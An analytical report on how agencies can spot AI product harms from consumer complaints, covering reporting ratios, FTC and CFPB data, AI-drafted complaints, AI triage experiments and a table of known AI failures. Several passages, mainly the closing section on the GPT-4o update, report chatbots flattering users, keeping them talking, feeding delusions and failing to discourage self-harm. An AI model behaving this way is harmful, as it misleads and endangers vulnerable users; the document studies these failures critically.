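Agencies seldom know the exposure, meaning how many people used a product in a particular way. A developer may announce its total number of users, but not how many asked about psychiatric medicines last month. Drug regulators who receive reports of side effects often don't know how many people took the drug either. They get around this with disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of reports about one product with the mix for others. If liver damage makes up a far larger share of reports for one drug than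 for other drugs, that drug is worth investigating.

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. It divides the share of a product's reports that describe a particular harm by the share of a comparison group's reports that describe the same harm. The example below uses WIRED's set of 200 ChatGPT complaints, seven of which alleged delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. The comparison group is invented because nobody has published a suitable one.

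| | Delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (real) | 7 | 193 | 200 |
| Other consumer software (invented) | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The ratio is 3.5% divided by 1%, or 3.5. A common screening rule in drug safety requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what they would be if both groups had the same mix of complaints. A value of 4 or more would arise by chance a little less than one time in 20. Here chi-squared is about 7.5, or 5.8 with the usual correction for small numbers, so the complaints pass all three tests. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 1.3 to 9.1.

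The result is also fragile. If a stricter reader accepted only four of the seven complaints as reports of delusions, the ratio would fall to 2 and chi-squared to 1.4, and the signal would disappear. If a billing error instead led another 200 people to complain about ChatGPT, seven of 400 complaints would involve delusions and the ratio would drop to 1.75, even though just as many people had reported delusions.

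The choice of comparison group can hide a fault. If every chatbot fed delusions to the same extent, comparing ChatGPT with other chatbots would give a ratio of about 1. An analyst should therefore also compare ChatGPT with ordinary software, which would reveal a fault common to all chatbots.

Even a high ratio based on hundreds of complaints wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused delusions. Chatbots may attract people who are already unwell, as Replika's research suggested, and delusions would then appear more often in complaints even if the chatbot had made nobody worse. The ratio also doesn't measure how common the problem is, since it leaves out everyone who used ChatGPT and didn't complain.

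Publicity can produce a high ratio without any change in the product. Suppose that only two of the seven people would have complained without news coverage of chatbots and delusions. Two complaints out of 195 is about 1%, the same as in the invented comparison group, so the ratio would be close to 1. If the other five complain because they read a news story and recognise what happened to them or their relatives, the ratio rises to 3.5.

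Complaints that follow a news story may still be true, and may describe events that happened long before it appeared. Publicity raises the reporting rate, which helps an agency find cases but makes comparisons with products that got no coverage unreliable. An analyst can partly correct for this by recording both when the harm happened and when the person complained. Complaints filed before the coverage deserve more weight because the coverage can't have prompted them.

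### Who complains, and to whom

Most fraud victims never tell a public agency. In *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, Anderson (2021) analysed FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases, the victim had complained to someone other than family and friends. About 30% complained to the seller or manufacturer, and 12% to a bank, card company or other payment service. Less than 3% complained to any government body, and under 1% to a state or federal agency. In total, 4.8% complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

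Sellers therefore heard from at least ten times as many victims as all government bodies combined. If users of AI products behave similarly, a company's support inbox should accumulate complaints well before an agency's database does. This is a serious problem for the idea that consumer agencies notice faults first. The problem is less serious where nobody reads the inbox, or where it belongs to a deployer that never passes complaints on to the developer.

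Complaint rates varied widely by type of fraud. Among people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to someone, compared with less than 20% of those who paid for a fraudulent computer repair. Around 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, but less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did. A wrong charge is obvious on a bank statement. Someone whose diet pills don't work may blame their own willpower, and someone who pays for a needless computer repair may be satisfied with it. Like ineffective diet pills, bad advice from a chatbot seems harder to recognize than a wrong charge.

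Surveys depend on what people remember and recognise. Raval, an economist at the FTC, avoided this problem in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018) by starting with the customer databases of companies that had faced legal action. The paper compared the victims in nine cases with the people who had complained about the same companies.

| Case | Victims | Approximate average loss | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
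|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (name withheld) | 12,311,307 | $40–$90 | 0.35 |
| Ideal (payday loan applications) | 2,010,169 | $30–$40 | 0.70 |
| SimplePure (dietary supplements) | 681,124 | $90 | 0.95 |
| WinFixer (computer security) | 304,493 | $60 | 3.5 |
| Platinum (payday loan applications) | 69,576 | $110 | 7.3 |
| AdvStrategy (business opportunity) | 11,361 | $2,200 | 28.3 |
| Guidance (business coaching) | 6,696 | $1,600–$8,000 | 28.8 |
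| PHLG (money transfers for impostor scams) | 2,641 | $500 | 109.4 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | 1,801 | $2,800 | 143.8 |

The highest complaint rate is about 400 times the lowest. People who lost more were generally more likely to complain, but the size of the loss doesn't explain all of the variation. AdvStrategy and MoneyNow both sold business opportunities and cost their victims similar amounts, yet MoneyNow's victims complained five times as often.

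Raval also found that some communities complain less than others. As the share of black residents in a zip code rises from 0% to 100%, the complaint rate falls by 61% relative to the rate of victimisation. The fall is 43% for Hispanic residents. These are differences between areas, so they don't show directly which individuals complained.

Raval thinks the gap is more likely to come from lower social trust than from people in these areas knowing less about where to complain. If lack of knowledge were the cause, the gap should shrink when victims lose thousands of dollars and have a strong reason to find out, but it didn't. Distrust of government in particular doesn't fit well, because complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private, showed the same pattern.

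Agencies can correct for some of this by giving more weight to complaints from areas that complain less. Raval calculated that complaints from majority-black areas should count about twice as much as those from the median zip code. With such weights, heavily black areas had more than three times the victimisation rate of areas with few black residents, although their raw complaint rate was only slightly higher. If a fault in a lender's chatbot mostly affected customers in heavily black areas, an agency that looked only at raw counts could badly underestimate the problem.

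### Scaling up from reports to losses

The FTC uses Raval's work to estimate how much money Americans lose to fraud, including losses that go unreported. Its *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) assumes that Sentinel contains 2.0% of losses from people who lost under $1,000 and 6.7% of losses from those who lost more, and divides the reported losses by these rates. For 2024, $154 million in small reported losses becomes $7.7 billion, and $12.6 billion in larger ones becomes about $188 billion, for a total of $195.9 billion.

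The report also gives a far lower estimate of $31.3 billion, which assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more filed a report. Such losses made up 93% of all the money reported lost in 2024. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that high, so the FTC had to guess how often people report losses of that size, the rate that most affects its total.

The rates for smaller losses are also unreliable. Both match simple averages of the rates in Raval's table. The 6.7% is the average of three cases, which range from 2.8% to 14.4%. The 2.0% is the average of the other six, and most of it comes from PHLG, which had only 2,641 victims. Without PHLG, the average would be 0.26%. Weighting all six cases by number of victims gives about 0.05%, or one complaint for every 1,900 victims. For the wellness app with ten million users, the FTC would receive two or three complaints a year at the 0.26%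 rate, compared with 20 at the 2.0% rate.

The latest adjustment, published in October 2026, is just as uncertain. It produced the estimate given earlier for Americans over 60, whose upper figure of $119.5 billion is about nine times the lower one. Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, puts the lower figure at $13.3 billion, slightly below the $13.5 billion in Novak's article. Very large losses again account for most of the money. Almazora (2026), in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*, notes that losses above $100,000 were only 6% of older adults' loss reports but 70% of the money.

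The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* takes a simpler approach and multiplies all losses reported to IC3 in 2025 by 7.1, which gives $148.2 billion. Its announcement, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about 7.1 times the $893 million in IC3's AI-related complaints. This calculation assumes that victims of AI-enabled fraud report at the same rate as other victims. It also multiplies errors in the AI label. If a complaint about nonexistent "AI trading software" is labeled AI-related, the estimate includes about seven times the reported loss. These problems make the $6.3 billion estimate too unreliable to guide policy.

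### When victims don't recognise the harm

For many AI failures the reporting rate is probably lower than for fraud, because people can drop out at more steps. Suppose half the people harmed by the wellness app notice that something is wrong, a fifth of those connect it to the chatbot, and 5% of those complain to the FTC. The reporting rate is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If 100 of the app's one million users are harmed each year, the FTC should expect one complaint every two years. These numbers are invented, but each could easily be lower.

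Relatives can file some of the missing reports, as the Utah mother did. In fraud cases, reports by someone other than the victim are more common when the victim is very old. According to the FTC, someone else filed 15.8% of the 2024 reports for people aged 80 and over, compared with less than 4% for each age group under 70. Median losses were also larger in third-party reports at every age, perhaps because relatives step in only when the harm is serious. Chatbot harm to a young adult who lives alone could therefore go unreported for a long time, and the cases that do reach an agency may be unusually severe.

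Developers could use Raval's method to measure the reporting rate for AI failures directly. After confirming a fault, a developer could search its logs for every conversation in which the chatbot gave the faulty advice, then ask the FTC how many of those users had complained. The logs would include people who never realised anything was wrong. They wouldn't show which users had followed the advice, so the result would be a rate per faulty answer, not per injury. Even so, it would be far better than using the reporting rate for payday loan scams.

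### Comparing trends in harm and exposure

Until someone measures reporting rates, an analyst can avoid part of the problem by comparing two periods. If the same share of harmed people complain in both years, a doubling of complaints means a doubling of harm, however small that share is. The framework that Mengesha and colleagues proposed in 2026 relies on this logic. The comparison fails when the reporting rate changes. For example, the FTC cites research by Grosz and Raval showing that redesigning its reporting website substantially increased the number of reports.

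An analyst who uses the framework first writes a "monitoring question" that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For the lithium case, the question might be "Among US users of wellness apps who ask a chatbot about a prescribed psychiatric drug, how many each year receive advice to stop taking it?" The wording settles in advance whether a near miss counts, which the competing definitions of an incident leave open.

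Next, the analyst estimates the trend in harm and the trend in exposure separately. A direct measurement from an authoritative source is best. Failing that, the analyst combines partial sources, and failing that, asks experts for a plausible range. Cases in public incident databases set a minimum for the amount of harm. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, the analyst abstains. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding, which is sensible because an agency that must always produce a number will sometimes report one without enough evidence.

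Dividing harm by exposure shows whether each use is becoming more or less dangerous. The question then falls into one of four categories, depending on the two trends.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
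| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still affected |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue what is working |

If either trend is flat or too uncertain to call, the question is unclassifiable. The categories describe only direction, so a "receding" harm may still injure more people than an "escalating" one.

### The chatbot and self-harm case

Mengesha and colleagues tested the framework on American users who sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, and compared 2024 with 2025.

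No source reported the number of relevant conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues used user numbers and web traffic to estimate that weekly American users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's 0.15% to all these users, which gave roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

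To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's grades for its models' responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They assumed that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. This produced an estimate of about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm therefore rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by a little under half. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its result is about right.) The classification was "mitigating", with medium confidence. In a simulation that allowed for errors in the estimates, "mitigating" got 58.6% of the weight, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

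The case shows why exposure matters. Total estimated harm rose even though each conversation had probably become safer. But the evidence for that improvement comes almost entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models, extended to every other company's chatbot. The harm estimate is the number of conversations multiplied by the share of undesired responses, so dividing it by the number of conversations only gives back that share, 60% in 2024 and about 33% in 2025. Applying OpenAI's figures to other chatbots also became riskier over this period because OpenAI's share of users was falling.

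The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently. An error in the user numbers would affect both and largely cancel out, so the simulation probably overstates the uncertainty from those numbers. It may not allow enough for the chance that other companies' chatbots didn't improve as ChatGPT did.

Annual totals also hide changes within the year. On these assumptions, nothing improved until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. For the first seven months of the year, use grew and each conversation was as risky as before, so the number of harmful conversations must have grown just as fast as use. A warning would have been most useful during those months, but a comparison of whole years can't provide one.

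Outside reports added very little. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's incident monitor, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matches in 2024 and twelve in 2025, but only six of the twelve were individual cases. The rest were safety tests and broad reports, including an OpenAI statement about its own users. Undesired responses don't always cause injury, so four million cases would not be expected to appear in the news. The contrast still suggests that outsiders can identify the problem and describe its worst outcomes, while the company has most of the data needed to measure it.

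The framework works less well for crime. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify deepfake scams or cyberattacks, because criminals don't disclose how many people they target and few people report failed attempts. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using a broad population as the exposure, rather than the people criminals had tried to deceive. Records from scam-checking services such as Singapore's ScamShield could supply some of the missing data on attempts.

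The method also can't discover a new kind of harm, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Like a scripted audit, it requires someone to choose a question first. A single complaint can suggest that question, even if complaints never provide enough data to answer it.

### Have complaints predicted trouble in finance?

Financial regulators have collected complaints for much longer than anyone has collected reports about chatbots, so finance should show whether complaints predict enforcement or a company's failure, but direct evidence is hard to find. The FTC says that Sentinel data helped start many of its fraud cases. This shows that investigators find complaints useful, but not how often complaints surge without enforcement or a company's failure following.

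Raval's nine cases can't settle this either. FTC staff searched for completed legal cases, and Raval kept only those with at least 150 complaints. All nine companies had therefore faced legal action, and we can't tell from the study how many others drew at least 150 complaints without facing any. A proper test would rank every company by its complaints in one year and follow them all for several more. But because agencies use complaints to choose whom to investigate, complaints would predict enforcement to some extent even if they were a poor guide to wrongdoing.

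A four-case version of Raval's *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior* found that areas with more victims also had higher complaint rates, although victims vastly outnumbered complaints. Complaint rates could therefore help an agency see where a known scheme is doing the most damage. It is less clear whether they could help it pick out a bad company from thousands of others.

The more recent *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tests prediction, but only of whether a complaint ends in a payment to the customer. Wang, Zhu and Chen used 176,942 CFPB complaints about checking and savings accounts. They trained a model on earlier complaints and tested it on later ones, about 15% of which ended in payment. The model used the narrative, its topics, and details such as the company and state. Given one complaint that ended in payment and one that didn't,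 it would rank the paid one higher about 78% of the time, compared with 69% for a simpler model based on word frequencies and 50% for guessing.

Wang and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such a model as an early alert. Their results show that narratives contain real information, but the model predicts refunds, not enforcement actions or bank failures. The company's identity was the best single predictor of how a complaint ended. Bank of America typically paid in 30% to 50% of cases, and Capital One in less than 15%. Bank of America may have made more mistakes that deserved compensation, or it may have been more willing to pay. A regulator that treated predicted refunds as a measure of harm could end up investigating a bank only because it pays more readily.

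With chatbots, agencies have a better way to check complaints, because testers can often try to reproduce the fault. For each group of similar complaints that passes its screening rule, an agency could have testers write prompts based on the narratives and record how often the chatbot repeats the behaviour. After a few dozen groups, the agency would have some idea of how much attention a ratio of 3.5 deserves.

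## AI-written complaints, rising volumes and the loss of public data

A chatbot can turn a few angry notes into a formal complaint in seconds. Agencies trying to detect AI failures now hear from people who would once have given up, but also from businesses that file in bulk, so a rise in complaints is harder to interpret.

### How much complaint text AI writes

The best measurement of AI use in complaints comes from the CFPB's published complaint narratives. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 687,241 of them, dated from January 2022 to August 2024. They estimated the share of AI text in all the complaints from a given period rather than classifying individual complaints, because detectors can mistake the writing of non-native speakers for AI text.

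The method works because language models use some words more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences written by people and 5% of those written by AI. If it appears in 2% of the sentences filed in one month, about a quarter of that month's sentences probably came from AI. The real calculation combines many words.

In complaints filed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the method attributed 1.5% of the text to AI, which gives an idea of its error. The estimate rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% by August 2024. These are shares of sentences, not complaints, and many people may have used AI for only a paragraph.

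In tests on mixtures with a known share of AI text, the method overestimated that share by about two percentage points, so the true figure for August 2024 may have been closer to 16%. But it misses AI text that people have heavily edited, so Liang and colleagues suggest treating their estimates as a lower bound. The slow growth after August 2023 could mean that adoption had levelled off, or that newer models wrote more like people.

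AI use was higher in highly urban areas (18.2%) than elsewhere (10.9%). It was also higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%), which is surprising because new technology usually spreads first among the better educated. Liang and colleagues see a possible equalising effect. They may be right, but the method can't show whether the consumer or a company acting for them used the AI. A firm that drafted complaints with ChatGPT for clients in poorer areas would produce the same pattern. Bulk filing might also explain some of the variation between states, from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, though small samples probably explain some too.

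Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for 2025 or 2026. The evidence from Britain is anecdotal but points to a large increase. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial companies, has reported a sharp rise in AI-drafted complaints, according to TNO's *When AI floods government services*. Kommersant (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that a Labour Party official who handles correspondence said AI had helped write half of the emails the party received.

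### Why complaints to the CFPB doubled

The CFPB received 6,635,400 complaints in 2025, up from 3,187,900 in 2024 and about 352,400 in 2019, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). In June 2026 the CFPB blamed the growth in credit reporting complaints on several overlapping causes:

- credit repair firms, which charge people to get negative entries removed from their credit reports
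- social media influencers who urge their followers to complain
- AI tools that act on a consumer's behalf
- new businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information

It didn't estimate how much each had contributed. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies that the volume mainly reflects real errors in credit reports and frustration with how credit bureaus handle disputes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

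The CFPB's figures help to narrow down the causes.

| Complaints about | 2019 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit or consumer reporting | About 150,000 | 5.8 million | About 38 times |
| Everything else | About 200,000 | About 830,000 | About 4 times |

Anyone can use a chatbot to complain about a mortgage or a bank account, so AI alone is unlikely to explain why credit reporting complaints grew so much faster. Something specific to credit reporting, such as credit repair or worsening errors, must have contributed. Total complaints also nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Instant payments and virtual currencies account for too few complaints to explain much of the total, although one of the database's designers told American Banker in *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* that public concern about them was driving complaints.

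There is substantial evidence of abuse, but most of it comes from one credit bureau. In 2025 companies returned about 470,000 complaints because they suspected fraud and 63,000 because an unauthorised third party was involved, together about 9% of those the CFPB had sent them. The bureau accounted for more than 90% of the fraud returns. It may attract far more abuse than its competitors, but it seems more likely that it uses the fraud label more freely.

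There is also good evidence of real problems. In 2025, the three national credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected credit report, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Not every change proves an error, because a bureau might delete a disputed entry when that is cheaper than investigating, but the additional complaints can't all have been worthless. They do seem to have been weaker on average. More than half of credit reporting complaints led to relief in 2024, according to ProPublica, compared with about 40% in 2025. Very roughly, 30% of the additional complaints led to relief.

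Even the complaint total is easy to misread. Since 2017, consumers have been able to name up to four companies in one submission, which the CFPB counts as up to four complaints, according to its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). Someone who reports the same error at all three credit bureaus therefore adds three complaints to the total.

### Where the "fivefold" claim comes from

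Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that complaints had risen fivefold "by September 2026" and attributes the rise to AI-assisted filing. The complaints were of all kinds, not just about generative AI as the title could suggest, and the rise ended in 2025.

The claim appears to come from a September 2026 TechCrunch article. Sizov (2026) gives the period as 2022 to 2025 in a Ukrainian version of the article. The CFPB's totals are consistent with that period. The agency received 994,000 complaints in 2021 and 1,657,600 in 2023. If it received about 1.3 million in 2022, the 2025 figure would be five times as large.

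The article draws on *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), which makes no such claim about AI's effect on the CFPB. The paper collects 84 cases in which demand for a government service surged and officials or reputable outsiders attributed the surge to AI. Schmitz and colleagues caution that their method can't show that AI caused any surge, or how large its effect was. They have figures over time for only 25 of the cases, and some of those series began rising before ChatGPT's release, so the data don't support Sizov's statement that demand in most of the 84 cases was flat until 2022.

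### Easier to complain, harder to notice

People who write poorly, or in a second language, gain the most from AI help with complaints. A borrower whose bank's chatbot gave her false information might know what happened but struggle to explain it in order. AI could help her include the date, the charge and the chatbot's words. It could also help her find the right agency to contact, since many victims never contact one.

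Making it slightly easier to report a problem can greatly increase the number of reports. Schmitz and colleagues cite an app for requesting city services in Boston that led to a 33% increase in reports. An analyst who saw only the reports might have concluded that the city was deteriorating. AI can raise the reporting rate in the same way, which makes it harder to compare harm from one year to the next.

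Bulk filing creates a different problem by making important complaints harder to find. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 complaints an agency receives describe the same dangerous fault in a chatbot, and an analyst reads 500 at random. She should find about ten. If 9,000 template complaints about credit reports arrive as well and she still reads 500, she should find only about one, and there is a 36% chance that she will find none. Banks cause the same problem when they file too many suspicious activity reports.

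Software that removes near-identical complaints before anyone reads them can also remove genuine ones. According to Mondaq, credit bureaus use software that rejects batches of complaints with common phrases, and the CFPB has acknowledged that this creates difficulty when consumers draft complaints with ChatGPT. Two strangers who ask a chatbot for help with the same problem may get very similar text, while a bulk filer can ask it to word every complaint differently. Companies use templates too, and the CFPB found that the credit bureaus had sent some near-identical replies more than 1,000 times.

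AI can also change what a complaint alleges. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had a language model rewrite CFPB complaints with instructions to preserve every fact. Two other models checked a sample for changes that could reasonably affect the outcome. One flagged such changes in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%, mostly to amounts, certainty, responsibility or events. Their results often differed, so the true rate is uncertain. An assistant asked to make a complaint about a chatbot sound professional might paraphrase the chatbot's exact words. Agencies could reduce this risk by also asking for the original conversation.

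### New hurdles at the CFPB

The CFPB has responded partly by making complaints harder to file. On February 4, 2026, it added warnings and required people to agree to statements about their eligibility, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026). National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* explains that the notices tell people to dispute a credit report error with the credit bureau first, then wait 45 days before complaining to the CFPB.

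The changes announced on June 24 went further. People who create online accounts must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and third parties must disclose their involvement. The CFPB also plans to check addresses and has given companies more detailed rules for classifying their responses. It is considering new categories that would let companies return complaints from people who appear to be abusing the system or who haven't first disputed an error with the credit bureau.

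Identity checks are a sensible response to bulk filing because they make it harder for one firm to pose as hundreds of consumers. They will do less to stop a real person from submitting a weak complaint written by AI. They may also deter people who have no mobile phone or already struggle with the form. Limiting complaints from a single internet address would be worse, because people without broadband at home may share a library computer. A lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center raised this concern, though the CFPB has not announced such a limit.

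Letting credit bureaus return complaints because the consumer hadn't first disputed the error with them could be a more serious problem. About 90% of consumers with complaints about the bureaus say they have already disputed the error. From 2024 to mid-2025, Experian's records generally matched this, but Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. If the CFPB relied on the bureaus' records, Equifax and TransUnion could return most of their complaints.

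The June changes also make comparisons over time harder. A fall in complaints could mean less abuse or fewer genuine complaints getting through. The CFPB now counts a complaint as backlogged only after 30 days, so the reported backlog could shrink without staff working any faster.

### The end of published narratives

On August 14, 2026, the CFPB stopped publishing new complaint narratives and the charts that accompanied its database. It noted that publication was discretionary and argued that it had been of little use. It described the narratives as unverified and one-sided, and said they didn't always allege a violation of the law. It also argued that they were an unrepresentative sample, so they could mislead consumers and needlessly harm companies' reputations.

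Critics quoted in the National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* reply that consumers had consented to publication. They argue that the press, Congress and law enforcement used the narratives to find problems, and that companies had more reason to fix problems the public could see. James Wylie of the National Fair Housing Alliance warned that discrimination would become harder to prove.

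The CFPB is right that complaints have limits, which is a reason to label narratives clearly and interpret them carefully. Hiding the narratives doesn't make the remaining data more representative. Bulk filing can easily distort complaint counts, and reading the narratives was one of the few ways outsiders could check for this.

Outside researchers can still use the old narratives, which the CFPB has moved to an online reading room. They can also still count complaints and outcomes, as News 12 did in November for three states. For complaints filed since the change, however, they can no longer:

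- search the text for a chatbot, an AI company or a new type of fault
- estimate how much of the text AI wrote, as Liang and colleagues did
- look for templates and duplicates, or test the CFPB's explanation for the rise in complaints
- train or check models that predict outcomes from narratives, as Wang and colleagues did

The CFPB may release some of this information in response to public records requests. Journalists obtained the FTC's complaints about ChatGPT this way, but requests are much slower than searching a public database, and a researcher has to know what to ask for. Suppose 20 borrowers at different banks complained that a chatbot had wrongly told them they could skip a payment. Before August, a researcher could have found any published narratives in an afternoon and suspected a common supplier. Now someone at the CFPB, or at an agency it shares complaints with, would have to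 notice the pattern.

### Relief since the cuts

Cuts in 2025 reduced the CFPB's funding by 46%, according to News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026). In New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, complaints rose by 29% over the past year while the number of consumers who got relief fell by 17%. Those figures imply that about 36% fewer consumers got relief per complaint.

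Nationally, companies paid complainants about $105 million in 2025, up 12% from $93.5 million in 2024, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). Because complaints more than doubled, the average payment per complaint fell from about $29 to $16. That average is a poor measure of the cuts' effect, because most of the growth was in credit reporting complaints, which almost never end in a payment.

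Senator Elizabeth Warren said that only 5% of complaints had ended in relief as of November 2025, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside the CFPB* (2026), but the CFPB's annual report puts non-monetary relief alone at 37% for the year. Warren's figure may cover a shorter period or use a different definition of relief. The CFPB found that companies had applied the "non-monetary relief" category inconsistently, so its new rules could change the reported rate even if outcomes for consumers stay the same.

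None of these figures isolates the effect of the cuts, but they suggest that people who complain are less likely to get something in return, which could eventually discourage them from reporting.

### Letting AI sort the complaints

An agency with millions of complaints and fewer staff has a reason to use AI to sort them. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had introduced AI tools in response to the surge. The CFPB seems to be an exception, since its official AI inventory lists no uses.

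Priest's experiment, published in November 2026, tested whether such a system would treat people differently because of how they write. In its main test, two language models each rewrote the same 1,000 CFPB complaints in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers of different ages, locations, education levels and social classes. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. Two were the language models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the third, Jev, gives a probability for each option.

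Writing that sounded older, more educated or wealthier got slightly better results, but payment rates never differed by more than half a percentage point. Changing the facts had at least 49 times as much effect as changing the style, so on average the systems' decisions depended mostly on what had happened.

Individual decisions were less reassuring. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about payment between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system and the set of rewrites. These rates matter more because the systems seldom awarded payments. GPT-4o-mini awarded them to 8.6% of versions and made different decisions for 3.8% of pairs. If one version won a payment, another version of the same complaint therefore had about a 22% chance of not winning one. For GPT-5-mini, the chance was about 28%.

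Some rewrites changed the facts, but the inconsistency was nearly as common among those that passed a factual check. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision nearly eliminated GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social class. However, it reversed two of Jev's gaps and didn't make individual decisions detectably more consistent. A majority vote across three styles helped only slightly.

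The experiment tested remedies, not whether a complaint deserved investigation, and two of the systems were small models well behind the best available in late 2026. But a triage system faces a similar problem, because serious AI failures will be rare among the complaints it processes. Even if it treats every group fairly on average, it could discard a crucial report because of how it happened to be worded. An agency could run several rewordings of each complaint through the system and send the complaint to a person if any version is flagged as serious. Staff would have to read a few more complaints, but that is usually better than missing the first report of a dangerous fault.

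Running the system repeatedly won't help with a complaint that it gets wrong every time. Priest's rewrites were meant to preserve a clear account of a financial problem, but the North Carolina user who accused OpenAI of stealing a "soulprint" didn't give the FTC such a clear account. A system might reject that complaint even if it were rewritten in all 36 styles, so staff would also need to read a random sample of the complaints it rejects.

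## Who noticed first in known AI failures

In several well-known cases, outsiders seem to have noticed AI failures before developers did. To check this, the table gives the lead time for each case, which is the time between the first external report of a fault and the developer's public acknowledgement of it. A long lead time can mean that the developer didn't know about the fault, or that it knew and said nothing, so the table also gives the earliest known sign of the fault inside the company.

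| Case | Earliest known internal sign | First outside notice | First report to an official body | Public acknowledgement | Correction | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Before release on 24–25 April 2025 | About 25 April 2025 | Unknown | 26–27 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 | 1–2 days |
| ChatGPT and delusions | March 2025 (2020 for a related risk) | March 2025 | March 2025 | 2 May 2025 in general terms, 27 October 2025 with figures | Partial, August and October 2025 | 1–2 months, or 7–8 months to the figures |
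| Grok's sexualised images | Unknown | By early January 2026 | By 7 January 2026 | 14 January 2026 | 9 and 14 January 2026, incomplete | At most 16 days from the feature's launch |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Late May 2026 | About 13 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | From 19 July 2026 | 5 days from Hugging Face's announcement |
| Kumma, the talking bear | Unknown | Late 2025 | Unknown | The day after the testers' report | Partial, by December 2025 | 1 day from publication |
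| Cambodian scam network using ChatGPT | Unknown | Unknown (a lead from WhatsApp) | Unknown | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Romance-scam bot using Claude | By August 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | August 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |

"First" here means first on record. WIRED's set of complaints about ChatGPT goes back to January 2023, so the FTC may have heard about delusions before the Utah mother's complaint in March 2025.

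In the first five cases, outsiders spoke publicly before the developer did. But in at least two of them, the flattering update and the Hugging Face break-in, the developer's staff had already seen warning signs.

### The GPT-4o update and users with delusions

In spring 2025 OpenAI's engineers made many versions of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI then tested these versions on some of its users. They preferred one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was wrong with HH because it flattered people and did too much to keep them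 talking. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April.

Users complained about the GPT-4o update immediately. One jokingly asked ChatGPT whether to open a soggy cereal café, and it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman confirmed over the weekend that the company knew about the problem, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday, which took about a day. There is no sign that a consumer agency played any part.

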